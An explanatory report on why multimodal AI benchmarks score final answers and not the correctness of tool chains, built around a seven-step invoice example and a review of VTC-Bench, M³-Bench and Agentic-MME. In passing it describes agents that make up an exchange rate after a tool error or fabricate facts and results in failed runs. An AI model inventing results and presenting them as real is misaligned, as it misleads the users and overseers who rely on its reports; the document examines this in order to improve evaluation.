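# Why benchmarks for multimodal AI do not test whether tool chains are correct

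## What is a tool chain in a multimodal system, and where can it break?

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in or produces more than one kind of data, such as text, images, audio or video. It usually relies on outside programs, called tools, to do things like crop a photograph, look up an exchange rate or change a spreadsheet, and many tasks need several tools in a row. A tool chain is a set of tool calls in which later calls use the results of earlier ones. Developers compare these systems with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most multimodal benchmarks score the answer at the end of the chain, which can be right even when some of the calls that led to it were wrong.

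*A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two designs. In the older design, developers write the workflow in advance and the model fills a fixed role at each stage. In the newer one, the model chooses each action based on what has happened so far. The image tools in the survey include cropping, zooming, rotation, contrast enhancement, object detection and depth estimation. A model that chooses its own steps can get their order wrong, whereas in a fixed workflow the developer is responsible for the order.

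### An invoice in seven steps

A user sends a sideways photo of an invoice and wants the total entered in a spreadsheet in dollars. The invoice lists two items, at €800 and €450, and gives the total as "1.250,00 €". In this common European format, the full stop separates thousands and the comma marks decimals. At $1.10 per euro, the right entry is $1,375.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
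|---|---|---|
| 1. Rotate | the photo and an angle | an upright image |
| 2. Locate the total | the upright image | a box in pixel coordinates |
| 3. Crop | the upright image and the box | a small image of the total |
| 4. Read the text | the small image | the characters "1.250,00 €" |
| 5. Parse the amount | the characters | the number 1250 and the currency, euros |
| 6. Convert the currency | the number and two currencies | 1375, in dollars |
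| 7. Write the row | the dollar amount and a spreadsheet | a changed spreadsheet |

A strong multimodal model might well read this invoice directly, without steps 2 to 4. But multimodal agents often use separate tools for text recognition, object detection and page layout (Xu, 2026, *AI Agent Systems*). One advantage is that people can inspect the intermediate results before the system acts on them. Here, they can check whether the cropped image shows the total.

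### What happens in one call

Three parts work together: the model, the tools and the orchestrator. The orchestrator is the software around the model that runs tool calls, returns results, handles errors and keeps state. Some authors call it the harness. It gives the model a schema for each tool, a machine-readable description of the fields and data types that the tool accepts or returns. The model itself runs nothing. It emits a piece of structured text with the name of a tool and the arguments for it. For step 3, in simplified form, that text could look like this:

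```json
{ "name": "crop_image",
  "arguments": { "image": "file:///work/invoice_upright.png",
                 "left": 880, "top": 1490,
                 "width": 260, "height": 60 } }
```

The orchestrator checks the call against the schema, passes it to the cropping program and collects the result:

```json
{ "content": [ { "type": "resource_link",
                 "uri": "file:///work/total.png",
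                 "name": "total.png",
                 "mimeType": "image/png" } ],
  "isError": false }
```

This result goes back to the model, which outputs the next call or a final answer. Xu describes the full cycle as observing, retrieving from memory, proposing an action, validating it, executing it and updating memory.

A tool can return text, an image that the model can see, or, as here, a reference to a file. With a file reference, the model has only the file name and cannot see what the crop contains unless the orchestrator also loads the image.

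### What MCP standardises

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to tools. The current version dates from 28 July 2026. Its main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The next version is due on 30 March 2027, according to the roadmap updated in November (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

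In MCP, a server offers tools and a client inside the orchestrator calls them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's page on this exchange, defines how a client requests the list of tools, how it calls one and the format of a result. Every tool has a name, a description and an input schema. A result can hold text, images, audio, and files or other resources, either linked or embedded. A separate field holds structured content, which is machine-readable data such as named fields.

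A tool may also have an optional output schema. If it does, the server must return structured results that conform to the schema, and the client "should" check that they do. A result can pass this check and still be wrong. In the specification's weather example, the output schema requires the temperature to be a number, but the word "celsius" appears only in a description meant for readers, so a Fahrenheit reading would pass.

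The current version of the Model Context Protocol has no sessions, according to its *Key Changes* (2026). A server that needs to connect one call with the next therefore issues an explicit identifier, which the model must pass back as an ordinary argument. Model Context Protocol reports that this works better than hidden session state because the model can see the identifier. However, the model can also pass the wrong identifier. The original photo and the upright version both have valid file names, so a schema check won't catch the mistake if the model confuses them.

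The other feature is that a tool can return the same result in two forms, ordinary content and structured content. Model Context Protocol reports that this has confused developers and led to differing implementations, and it plans a redesign. Until then, two orchestrators may pass different parts of the same result to the model.

MCP also separates protocol errors from tool execution errors. A protocol error means the request itself was faulty, for example because it named an unknown tool. A tool execution error means the tool encountered a problem, such as a date in the wrong format, and it is returned as a result with an error flag. Clients should show execution errors to the model and may show it protocol errors. The standard does not specify which tool should come next, or guarantee that a box's pixel coordinates refer to the image the next tool will crop.

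### Where the chain can break

The model can choose the wrong tool. If it calls one that describes pictures in general terms instead of one that reads text, it may get back only a statement that the photo shows an invoice. It can also call tools in the wrong order. If it locates the total before rotating the photo, the box's coordinates are for the sideways image, and using them to crop the upright image cuts out the wrong area. Some departures from the table are still correct, though. Locating and cropping the total in the sideways photo and then rotating only the crop could work just as well. Even when it calls the right tool at the right time, the model can pass the wrong arguments. If it swaps the two currencies, the converter divides by 1.10 instead of multiplying, and $1,136.36 ends up in the spreadsheet.

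Hand-overs between tools can fail even when each tool works as documented. Suppose the text reader correctly returns "1.250,00 €" but the parser uses American number formats. The parser treats the full stop as a decimal point and returns 1.25, the converter changes that to dollars, and the row shows $1.38. Besides number format, two tools also have to agree on the kind of data, the unit and the frame of reference.

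Tools also fail on their own. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe et al., 2026) collected 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public MCP repositories and used a language model to sort them. The model classed 14,829 threads as failures. In 10,393 of these, the tool returned an error message instead of a result. Another 2,141 concerned results with a valid structure but a wrong value, and in 1,217 the tool never answered. These counts reflect what people report, not how often tools fail in use, and wrong values that nobody notices go unreported. In the invoice example, an error from the rate service would be visible, but if the service returned 1.01 instead of 1.10, the spreadsheet would show $1,262.50 with no sign that the amount was wrong.

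Many systems keep information between runs, and it goes stale. If a system uses a stored rate of $1.05 from last month, it gets $1,312.50. It may also use a stored spreadsheet location that belongs to another client, and so put the correct figure in that client's file. This is a problem of memory scope, which is the user, task, project and period for which a stored item may be used.

The last step changes something outside the run, so it can have unwanted side effects. If the spreadsheet accepts the row but the confirmation never arrives, the model may repeat the call and enter $1,375 twice. Conventional software guards against this with a key that marks two requests as the same one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this guard is weaker when a model makes the calls, because the model writes each request afresh and the second version may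 no longer match the key. A test that only checks whether $1,375 is in the sheet would miss the duplicate.

### Seven steps at 95%

Suppose that each of the seven steps works 95% of the time. If errors are independent and nothing ever repairs them, the chance that all seven work is

0.95⁷ ≈ 0.698

or about 70%. Ten such steps give about 60%, the example in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026). Real systems can do better per call and still lose a good deal. *GraphFlow* (2026), a paper on automated workflows in clinics, reports a success rate of 97.08% for calls across a system boundary. On the same assumptions that comes to 86% for five calls and 74% for ten.

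Neither assumption is safe. Steps often share a cause of failure: a blurred photo makes the total harder to locate and also harder to read, so the two errors tend to fall in the same runs and leave more of the other runs clean. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, illustrate the effect with a coin. Two steps each succeed half the time, so multiplication predicts that both succeed in 25% of runs. If both succeed on heads, the true figure is 50%. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it is zero. In general, for two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation ρ between their outcomes,

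P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

so a positive correlation puts the true figure above the product and a negative one puts it below.

The 70% figure assumes that steps fail independently. *Odds Law* (2026) gives limits that hold under any pattern of dependence, as long as the result is correct only when every step is. The chain's success rate can be no higher than that of its weakest step, and no lower than one minus the sum of the error rates. For seven steps at 95%, the range is 65% to 95%, so dependence could raise the 70% figure by up to 25 points but lower it by only about 5. The little direct evidence available also suggests that dependence raises the success rate. Lin and colleagues tested two models in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and found that multiplying the separate step rates underestimated success on all but the shortest runs. They found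 no other direct measurements in the literature they surveyed, so the size of the effect in chains of image tools is an open question.

Multiplying the 95% success rates is exact, even when the steps depend on each other, if 95% is the chance that a step works given that every earlier step has worked. Testing each tool in isolation does not measure that chance.

The other assumption is that nobody repairs anything. Agents do retry failed calls and check their work, which can raise the figure, though it need not. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* models a checker that runs after every step and turns the success rate p into

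p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Here c is the share of errors that the checker catches, and r is the share of caught errors that it fixes. The false-alarm rate f is the share of correct steps that it flags, and b is the share of false alarms that damage a correct step. Suppose a checker catches 80% of errors and fixes three quarters of those, and half of its false alarms do damage. If it flags 2% of correct steps, the invoice chain rises from 70% to 81%. If it flags 10%, the chain falls to 61%, which is worse than having no checker.

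The invoice contains an easy check, since €800 and €450 add up to €1,250, not €1.25. Systems do not reliably use such evidence. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only 7 of those 68. A language model annotated the runs. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents correct a mistake and then succeed.

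### Model, orchestrator or tool?

The same wrong entry, such as the $1.38, can originate in different parts of the chain. If the parser's description limits it to American formats and the model passes it a European string anyway, the model made the error. If the description includes European formats, the error is in the parser. The orchestrator can also cause the error by dropping the model's correct label of the number as European before the call reaches the parser.

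Distinguishing model, tool and orchestrator faults requires four records of each call: what the model emitted, what the tool received, what the tool returned and what reached the model. An unexplained difference between the first two, or between the last two, points to the orchestrator. A wrong result from a correct request points to the tool. If the model emitted a wrong request despite having what it needed, the model is at fault.

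The 95 failures that Wang and colleagues studied usually began with the model. Forty began with a wrong decision despite adequate information, and 25 began when an agent made up a fact, result or argument. Only 7 began at the interface to a tool. Of the 95 runs, 88 came from a public corpus named Who&When. In those runs, the first error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through and became apparent much later.

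The orchestrator is easier to miss as a source of failure. A text search of the Who&When corpus found 26 runs, out of 58 with one multi-agent system, that crashed because of a content filter at the model's provider. In 25 of the 26, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The corpus's human annotators blamed one of the agents in all 25. Iannillo and colleagues ran the same models and tools under three orchestrators, using text-based agents, and found that the orchestrators differed in how well they tolerated injected tool faults, though they regard the evidence as suggestive. A benchmark score reported under only a model's name therefore measures that model with a particular orchestrator and set of tools.

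## What do standard multimodal benchmarks measure, and why?

Multimodal benchmarks usually measure final-answer accuracy, the share of tasks on which a model's final answer matches the expected one. If the invoice task were on such a benchmark, the model would receive the sideways photo and a request for the total in dollars, and $1,375 would count as correct however the model reached it.

### How a benchmark presents and scores an item

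MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU, a set of college-level questions that combine text and images in fields such as engineering, medicine and art. For each question, the model picks one of up to ten possible answers, and a script compares its choice with the answer key. In half of the test, the question is part of the image, so the model has to read it from a screenshot or photo.

MMMU-Pro gives ten options per question, which makes guessing less useful. A model that knows half of the answers and guesses the rest would score 62.5% on average with four options, but 55% with ten. MMMU-Pro also excludes questions that text-only models could answer. *MME-Survey* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that MMStar's developers found such questions in many existing benchmarks.

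Video-MME-v2 consists of multiple-choice questions about videos. It scores related questions as a group, which reduces the reward for a single lucky guess, but the group score still depends only on which options the model chose.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-level academic questions. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, call HLE multimodal, but only about 14% of the questions include an image, so an HLE score mostly reflects performance on text-only questions. Most questions are short-answer rather than multiple-choice. Because a model can phrase the same answer in several ways, evaluators usually have a second language model compare the response with the answer key.

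### What the newest releases report

Google DeepMind's score table for Gemini 4 lists two benchmarks under "Multimodal understanding", Chartography and Blueprint-Bench 2. Gemini 4 Carbon leads on both with 72.5% and 58.6%, compared with 71.0% and 49.7% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.3% and 51.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. The original Blueprint-Bench gave models photographs of an apartment and asked for a floor plan. The Blueprint-Bench 2 figure is a similarity score, which gives partial credit based on the finished plan.

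The September 2026 launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has no multimodal heading and lists results that depend on images under other headings. Under computer use, the model scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding a given element in a screenshot. Under professional work, it scores 0.84 out of 1 on transcribing images of string-quartet scores, compared with 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, and Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's results on professional, scientific and legal work.

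Neither Google DeepMind's table nor the tables for GPT-6 Astra include MMMU-Pro, but it is still in use. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Claude Opus 5 outscored all other models on the benchmark.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has better vision. Anthropic also tested the model on RoboDojo, where it controls a simulated two-arm robot from camera images. According to the announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), Fable 5.2 did better than other frontier models under the same orchestrator.

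Some published scores are labeled "with tools", which means the model was allowed to use tools, but the score can still depend only on the answer. *Humanity's Last Exam*, an unofficial copy of part of Anthropic's report on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes one such test. Mythos Preview could search the web, fetch pages and run code, and another model, Claude Opus 4.6, graded its answers. Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them.

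On 2,500 questions, that is a net gain of about 198 right answers. The tools could have corrected 198 wrong answers without spoiling any right ones, or corrected 398 and spoiled 200. Neither score shows how many tool calls were valid. Zoom AI set up its *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* partly because the official leaderboard excludes tools, but a separate ranking doesn't by itself change what the score measures.

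### Every route to the answer gets the same mark

Call a trajectory τ, its final answer a(τ) and the expected answer k. A benchmark that scores only the answer computes

s(τ) = 1 if a(τ) matches k, and 0 otherwise

Two trajectories with the same final answer therefore get the same mark, whatever calls they contain.

Four different runs on the invoice can all end with $1,375 and get full marks. In the first, all seven steps work. In the second, the model reads the photo directly and does the conversion itself. In the third, the rate service returns an error and the model makes up a rate of $1.10, which happens to be correct that day. In the fourth, the model writes the row to the spreadsheet twice before it answers. The third run would give a wrong answer once the rate changed, and the fourth leaves a duplicate in the accounts. Failed runs are also scored alike, so a run with one parsing error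 gets the same zero as a run in which the model never opens the photo.

Multiple-choice questions make this worse, because a model can guess after its tool chain has failed. Suppose the chain works in 70% of runs and the model guesses at random in the other 30%. The model would score 77.5% on questions with four options and 73% on questions with ten. With four options, about one in ten of its correct answers would come from a failed chain.

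There is some evidence from tests without tools that models can reach right answers without the right steps. A survey by Fu and colleagues describes We-Math, a benchmark that splits visual maths problems into smaller ones. Most of the models its makers tested tended to solve the full problem without being able to answer its parts, which the survey attributes to memorisation. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result does not show how often current models do this.

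Some benchmarks score more than the final answer. InfiMM-Eval, also in the survey, assesses intermediate steps in written reasoning, but not tool calls. In the HLE test of Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 read every transcript for signs that the model had found the answers on pages about HLE, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases wrong even if the answer was right. The trajectory could therefore change the score, but only for this kind of fault, so the check would have missed an invented exchange rate.

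ARC-AGI-3 puts models into games they have never played. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the benchmark counts how many actions a model needs as well as whether it completes a level. GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. An action count reveals wasted steps, but a short run can still contain an invalid step.

OpenAI also has an internal safety benchmark for computer use, with tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% (lower is better). Such a test can detect harmful side effects that an answer key would miss, but it does not check whether each tool call was correct.

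### Tools rarely fail during the test

In MMMU-Pro and the version of HLE without tools, the model receives each question's text and images. It uses no outside tools, so it has no tool failures to recover from.

When a benchmark allows tools, a search or page request can fail by accident. Anthropic's HLE test also blocked some web pages to keep the model from finding published answers. But the score does not measure how the model responded to these failures, so a reader cannot tell whether a system recovered from a failure or never encountered one.

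Even a large difference in recovery from tool failures might not show up in the score. Suppose two systems each answer 74% of questions correctly when their tools work, and a tool fails in 2% of runs. A system that always recovers scores 74%, while one that never does scores 72.5%. This 1.5-point gap is smaller than the sampling error on a single score, about ±1.7 points at 95% confidence for 2,500 questions. To measure recovery, a benchmark needs many more failures than ordinary use is likely to produce.

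Computer-use benchmarks are a partial exception. In OSWorld, the model operates desktop applications and sees what happens after each action, so it can notice and correct its mistakes. However, OpenAI and Google DeepMind report results on an offline subset. These tasks work without internet access, according to OpenAI, so no live website can fail during them.

Benchmark results can also leave out difficult runs. Agents' Last Exam tests multistep professional work, and its leaderboard score for Claude Fable 5.2 excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model was used, according to Newsroom America's report on OpenAI's announcement. This example involves a change of model, not a failed tool, but a benchmark of fallback behaviour should include such runs.

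### Each item starts from a clean state

Standard multimodal benchmarks consist of separate questions, and evaluators usually start each one with an empty history. When nothing carries over, the model cannot use the location of one client's spreadsheet in another client's task, so the benchmark cannot detect this kind of memory leak, even if it is common in deployed systems.

The usual ways of analysing results also assume that items are separate. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* collects results for 19 AI models on 1,792 HLE questions. It records a correct or incorrect mark for only 39% of the model-question pairs. Researchers can use such incomplete data because they assume that a model's answer to one question does not depend on which others it has seen.

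Memory can still matter within an item. In the HLE test with tools, the orchestrator summarized Mythos Preview's working record every 50,000 tokens (word fragments), up to a total of 3 million. A bad summary could lose something the model needed later. Any resulting errors would lower the final score, but readers couldn't tell from the score that the summary had caused them.

Long-context benchmarks test memory more directly. In OpenAI's MRCR v2, a model has to find the right passage among eight similar ones in a very long text. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts up to twice as long. The model is free to use everything in these texts, so the benchmark does not test whether it can avoid using some of the information it finds, as an assistant that works for several clients must.

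Some benchmarks use tasks with longer histories. ARC-AGI-3 rewards a model for applying what it learned earlier in a game. Vending-Bench 2 has a model run a simulated business over a long period and scores it on the money in the bank at the end. In both, earlier information belongs to the same task, so using it is normally correct.

### Few benchmarks test checking or integration

*Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of agents that operate computers or robots, indicates how rare the exceptions are. It divides each step of a task into five functions: perceiving the current state, anticipating the effects of possible actions, planning, acting and verifying the outcome. Most of the 64 benchmarks it analyses explicitly test acting, but only 5 assess anticipation and only 3 assess verification. In the other benchmarks, a failure to verify affects the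 score only if it makes the whole task fail.

Chen and colleagues count a second look as verification only if the agent judges whether the evidence supports the intended outcome, and then continues, retries, changes the plan or stops. For the invoice, that could mean checking the total against the two item prices. The survey includes benchmarks for robots, so 3 in 64 is not an estimate for tests of tool chains specifically. It still suggests that verification, the ability most relevant to silent failures, gets very little direct testing.

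Standard benchmarks also cover integration across modalities poorly. Most consist of isolated tasks, so a model can do well on charts and on speech without comparing a spoken number with one in a chart. Tool chains need this kind of comparison when a text reader's output doesn't match the image.

### Why benchmark makers score the answer

An answer key is relatively easy to make and can be used for every model. Fu and colleagues report that many benchmark makers turn their tasks into yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions because these are easy to quantify. A script can then grade thousands of answers at almost no cost. A person or another model has to judge free-form answers, and Fu and colleagues warn that language models make mistakes when they grade. Grading every tool call in a trajectory would give a model judge many more chances to be wrong.

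Scoring final answers also lets evaluators compare systems that work differently. One model may read the invoice directly while another uses seven tools, and the same answer key applies to both. Requiring the seven steps would unfairly fail the first model. Even models that use the same tools can call them in different orders. Benchmarks for multimodal tool use, such as VTC-Bench and TOBench, have to handle this variety when they check the calls themselves.

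Scores are harder to compare once tools and orchestrators are involved. GPT-6 Astra scores 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam in OpenAI's table and 73.1% on version 1.1 in Google DeepMind's. OpenAI notes that the BenchCAD scores for Claude models come from a modified version of the test. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, points out that Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Gemini 4 Carbon on the coding benchmark FrontierCode 2.0. A shared answer key does not remove these differences, but adding rules about individual calls would create more ways for set-ups to differ.

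Cost is another reason. Live services change, go down and charge for use, so someone has to maintain copies of them to keep results comparable. Runs can also be expensive. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per FrontierCode task at high effort and $44.70 at the maximum setting. Running each task once normally and once with each of four tool faults would cost about five times as much.

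### What accuracy scores are good for

Accuracy reasonably measures whether a model can solve a type of problem at all. In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% on HLE with tools and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. If each model answered all 2,500 questions, the 7.8-point gap is far too large to be sampling error, although differences in tool set-up could explain some of it. The scores are also useful for tracking progress, as long as the questions and settings stay the same.

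A test without tools can help identify a weakness. A model that does badly on ScreenSpot-Pro will probably struggle to click the right button in a longer task, so a developer could give it a separate tool for locating things on screen. A good score is weaker evidence that the model will succeed at the longer task, because earlier errors in the chain can change the input to the clicking step.

Accuracy also sets an upper limit on how often a system reaches a correct answer through a valid chain. If a model answers 57% of questions correctly, that limit is 57% of its runs. A low score is therefore enough to rule a system out for work that needs reliable chains. At 95% accuracy, the share could be anywhere from zero to 95%, and narrowing that range requires examining the trajectories.

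## How far do multimodal tool-use benchmarks check the chain itself?

Several multimodal benchmarks now check tool calls as well as answers, but they check very different things. Some mainly count the calls. Others compare each call with a reference trajectory (a sequence of tool calls that the benchmark's makers recorded as a correct solution) or inspect the images and files the tools produce. Five benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 cover most of this range. None of them deliberately makes a tool fail or tests what an agent carries over from earlier tasks.

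Two benchmarks from 2024, m&m's and GTA, already asked models to combine several tools in one task. *Agent-X* (Ashraf, Saqib et al., 2025) gives an example from each. The m&m's request spells out the steps: generate an illustration for a children's book, identify the objects in it and label them. The GTA question leaves more to the model, asking how much to pay for the soda in a photo, given the prices on a menu. To answer, the model needs tools that describe images, count objects and read text. GTA has 229 questions and 14 tools. Newer benchmarks offer up to 324 tools and often need longer chains.

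The models in the published results include Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models have since replaced them. The scores help identify what each test can detect, but they do not show how well the best models of December 2026 use tools.

### Counting the calls

*VTC-Bench* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) contains 680 problems about images and gives models 32 tools from OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library. The tools perform operations such as rotating an image, finding edges or measuring an area, and some need the output of another tool. Every problem has a reference trajectory of 1 to 10 tool calls, and the mean length is 5.04.

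The main score is still final-answer accuracy, and 79% of the problems are multiple-choice. Two other measures describe the chain. For each problem, let L_G be the number of calls in the reference trajectory, L_T the number the model made, and L_e the number that its final answer depended on. Over N problems,

length error = (1/N) Σ |L_G − L_T|

tool efficiency = Σ L_e / Σ L_T

To find L_e, Zhu and colleagues trace back from the final output to the original image and keep only the calls along the way.

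Neither measure depends on whether the calls were right. Suppose the reference trajectory for the invoice has the usual seven calls. A model makes the same seven, but the parser misreads the amount and $1.38 ends up in the spreadsheet. The length error is |7 − 7| = 0, and the efficiency is 7/7, or 100%, because every call contributed to the wrong amount. Another model reads the total from the photo and makes two calls, one to convert the amount and one to write it. It enters the right amount but gets a length error of |2 − 7| = 5.

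The measures detect wasted calls. If a model writes the correct row twice, it makes eight calls when only seven were needed, so the length error is 1 and the efficiency is 87.5%. But the measures also penalise checking. If a model reads the two item prices to confirm the total, it makes a call that the final answer may not depend on, and its efficiency falls.

Gemini 3.0 Pro made 5.04 calls per problem on average, exactly the reference mean, but its length error was 3.87 because it made too many calls on some problems and too few on others. Only 1.84 of its calls per problem contributed to the answer, an efficiency of 37%. GPT-5.2 made 13.23 calls per problem, with an efficiency of 17%. Using the same tool interface as Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Flash reached 50.7% accuracy with just 1.89 calls, close to Pro's 51.0%.

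Zhu and colleagues also read individual runs, which contain faults that the counts do not show. In one, the model drew circles and lines on an image at positions it had guessed, when it should first have used a tool to extract the coordinates. In another, it took a tool's output as the answer without checking it against the picture, and missed the object it was looking for.

### What a gain from tools can show

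Gemini 3.0 Pro answered 44.4% of the VTC-Bench problems correctly without tools and 51.2% when it could write code for the image operations. This net gain of 46 correct answers, or 6.8 points, is larger than sampling error would explain. The 95% margin of error on the difference would be about ±5.3 points even if the model's successes in the two conditions were unrelated.

So tool access probably helped this model with this kind of problem. Like the gain on HLE, this gain does not show how many chains were correct or how many answers the tools spoiled, but the results by category give a minimum for the second number. With tools, Gemini gave 53 more correct answers across seven of the nine categories. Its correct answers fell from 36 to 31 of 85 on counting and from 21 to 19 of 50 on restoring degraded images. Gemini therefore failed with tools on at least seven problems that it had solved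 without them, though a few answers would probably have changed in any repeat run.

The way a benchmark's makers choose tasks can also affect the gain from tools. For *Agentic-MME*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted tasks that needed tools, so annotators asked a leading model, such as Gemini 3 Pro, to describe an image and looked for details that it missed or made up. They then processed the image, for example by cropping it, checked that the same model could now see the detail, and wrote a question about it. On the finished benchmark, Gemini 3 Pro scored 30.2% without tools and 56.3% with them. Much of this gain may come from selecting details that such a model could see only after someone had processed the image. The gain on ordinary images could be a lot smaller.

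Wei and colleagues also compared image tools alone, web search alone, both and neither. On the hardest tasks, Qwen3-VL-235B scored 7.4% with neither, 6.3% with image tools, 11.1% with search and 19.2% with both. They conclude that the two kinds of tool help more together than the sum of their separate effects, and that image tools alone can do harm. But only about 81 tasks are at this level, so the apparent harm amounts to one task. The gain from both is about nine tasks, which is better evidence but still not much.

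### Comparing each call with a reference

A stricter test looks at each call individually. *M³-Bench* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this for multimodal tasks that use MCP tools. It has 28 kinds of task and 211 reference trajectories, with 1,337 calls in total. In one task, the model has to identify the products in a photo, look up their prices on Amazon and put the results in a table.

The scoring program first writes each call as a line of text that contains the tool's name and the arguments. A sentence encoder, which is a model that represents a text as a list of numbers, then turns the line into a vector. For a reference call with vector x and a call by the model with vector y, the similarity is

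s = x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

A value near 1 means the encoder treats the two lines as nearly equivalent. Two calls can match only if they use the same tool and their similarity meets a minimum threshold.

When a run uses the same tool several times, the program chooses the one-to-one pairing of calls with the highest summed similarity. For example, suppose the reference trajectory crops the total and then the date, and the model also makes two crops. The model's first crop has a similarity of 0.90 to the reference crop of the total and 0.85 to the crop of the date. Its second has similarities of 0.80 and 0.30. The program pairs the model's first crop with the date and its second with the total, for 0.85 + 0.80 = 1.65. Starting with the best single match would give only 0.90 + 0.30 = 1.20.

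The program uses these pairs to calculate recall, the share of reference calls that the model matched, and precision, the share of the model's calls that match a reference call. Other scores cover argument similarity, step order, and whether the model splits up calls that could run together or merges steps that depend on one another.

GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.482 out of 1. It matched 62.7% of the reference calls, but only 26.4% of its own calls matched a reference call. It made 14.8 calls per task, compared with about 6.3 in the reference trajectories. Some of the extra calls may have been reasonable, because the reference trajectories leave out failed and redundant calls, and a valid call to a different tool gets no credit. GPT-5 scored 0.290 for order, but Zhou and colleagues weight this score by recall, so it could not have exceeded 0.627 even if every matched call had been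 in the right order.

The matching ignores the step at which a call occurs. A model that sends the wrong arguments and then corrects them still gets credit for the corrected call, and the failed attempt lowers only its precision. This treats models that correct their mistakes more fairly than a step-by-step comparison would.

Similarity to a reference call is a weak test of a tool call's arguments. If a model swaps the two currencies in a currency conversion, its call still has the same tool and the same words as the reference, so a sentence encoder may well rate the two as almost identical. Requiring exact arguments would catch the swap, but it would also reject a crop that is a few pixels larger than the reference crop and works just as well.

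Zhou and colleagues chose this method over a model judge for individual calls. They argue that judges may favour models trained in a similar way, give credit for long explanations and rarely check arguments properly. They do use four judge models to score whether a run completed its task, and drop the highest and lowest scores.

They also rerun each model's calls and sort the outcomes. A call can have an unreadable format, name a tool that does not exist, contain invalid arguments, request something the server can't find, or succeed. Success means that the tool ran and returned a normal result, so the swapped currency conversion would count as a success.

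All of these checks need a recorded solution. AgentVista, a benchmark with 209 questions and four tools, requires long chains but has no reference trajectories, according to Zhu and colleagues. An evaluator can score a model's answers but cannot compare its tool calls with a known solution.

### Checking what the tools produced

A call to the right tool can still produce something useless, such as a crop of blank paper. Agentic-MME checks for this directly. Its 418 tasks involve image tools and, in some cases, web search. Annotators recorded a solution to each task, with more than 2,000 checkpoints in total. This took over ten hours of work per task.

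For an image step, the annotators saved the correct processed image and wrote a question about it, such as what road name it shows. A judge model then answers the same question using an image that the tested model produced. If its answer matches the annotators' answer, the image contains the necessary evidence. For a search step, another judge checks whether the results contain the expected information.

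Wei and colleagues score a model's choice of image tool separately from the image the tool produces. On the hardest tasks, Gemini 3 Pro passed 87.5% of the checks on whether it used the required tool at the right point, but only 28.8% of the checks on whether the resulting image showed the evidence. In the invoice example, a model that calls the cropping tool with coordinates from the sideways photo would pass the check on tool choice but fail the check on the image, so a benchmark that scored only tool choice would miss the error.

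Gemini 3 Pro's final-answer accuracy was 56.3% overall and 33.3% on the hardest tasks, compared with 93.8% and 82.3% for people. The abstract's lower figure for the hardest tasks, 23.0%, comes from runs in which the model wrote code instead of making structured tool calls.

Switching from code to structured calls changed GPT-5.2's behaviour much more than its answers. The model passed 10.4% of the image checks when it had to write code, mainly because it rarely wrote any image-processing code, and 58.1% with structured calls. Its accuracy rose only from 31.2% to 35.0%. A reader could not tell from the accuracy scores alone that the model had gone from hardly using the image tools to using them on most tasks.

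The checks on images have a generous rule. A checkpoint passes if any of the images that the model produced shows the evidence, because the model has then had a chance to see it. This rewards repeated attempts. If each crop has a 20% chance of showing the total, five independent crops have a chance of 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. The rule also doesn't check which crop the model used next, and in a tool chain the text reader needs the right one. A separate score for excess calls partly makes up for this. If the model makes C calls and the human solution has H, the score is

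max(0, C − H) / (H + 1)

A chain with five crops where one was enough would score 2, and a lower score is better. This formula gives a perfect score to a wrong chain of the right length, as does the length error in VTC-Bench.

Wei and colleagues also used their annotations to find out where models fail. Gemini 3 Flash solved 27.2% of the hardest tasks unaided, 36.3% when given the correct intermediate images, and 51.3% when also given a description of each step. Planning was therefore a large part of the difficulty, but the model still failed about half of the tasks when it was given the plan. Before including a task, the annotators confirmed that a leading model could solve it when given the correct intermediate results, so many of the remaining failures probably happened when the model had to carry out the steps itself.

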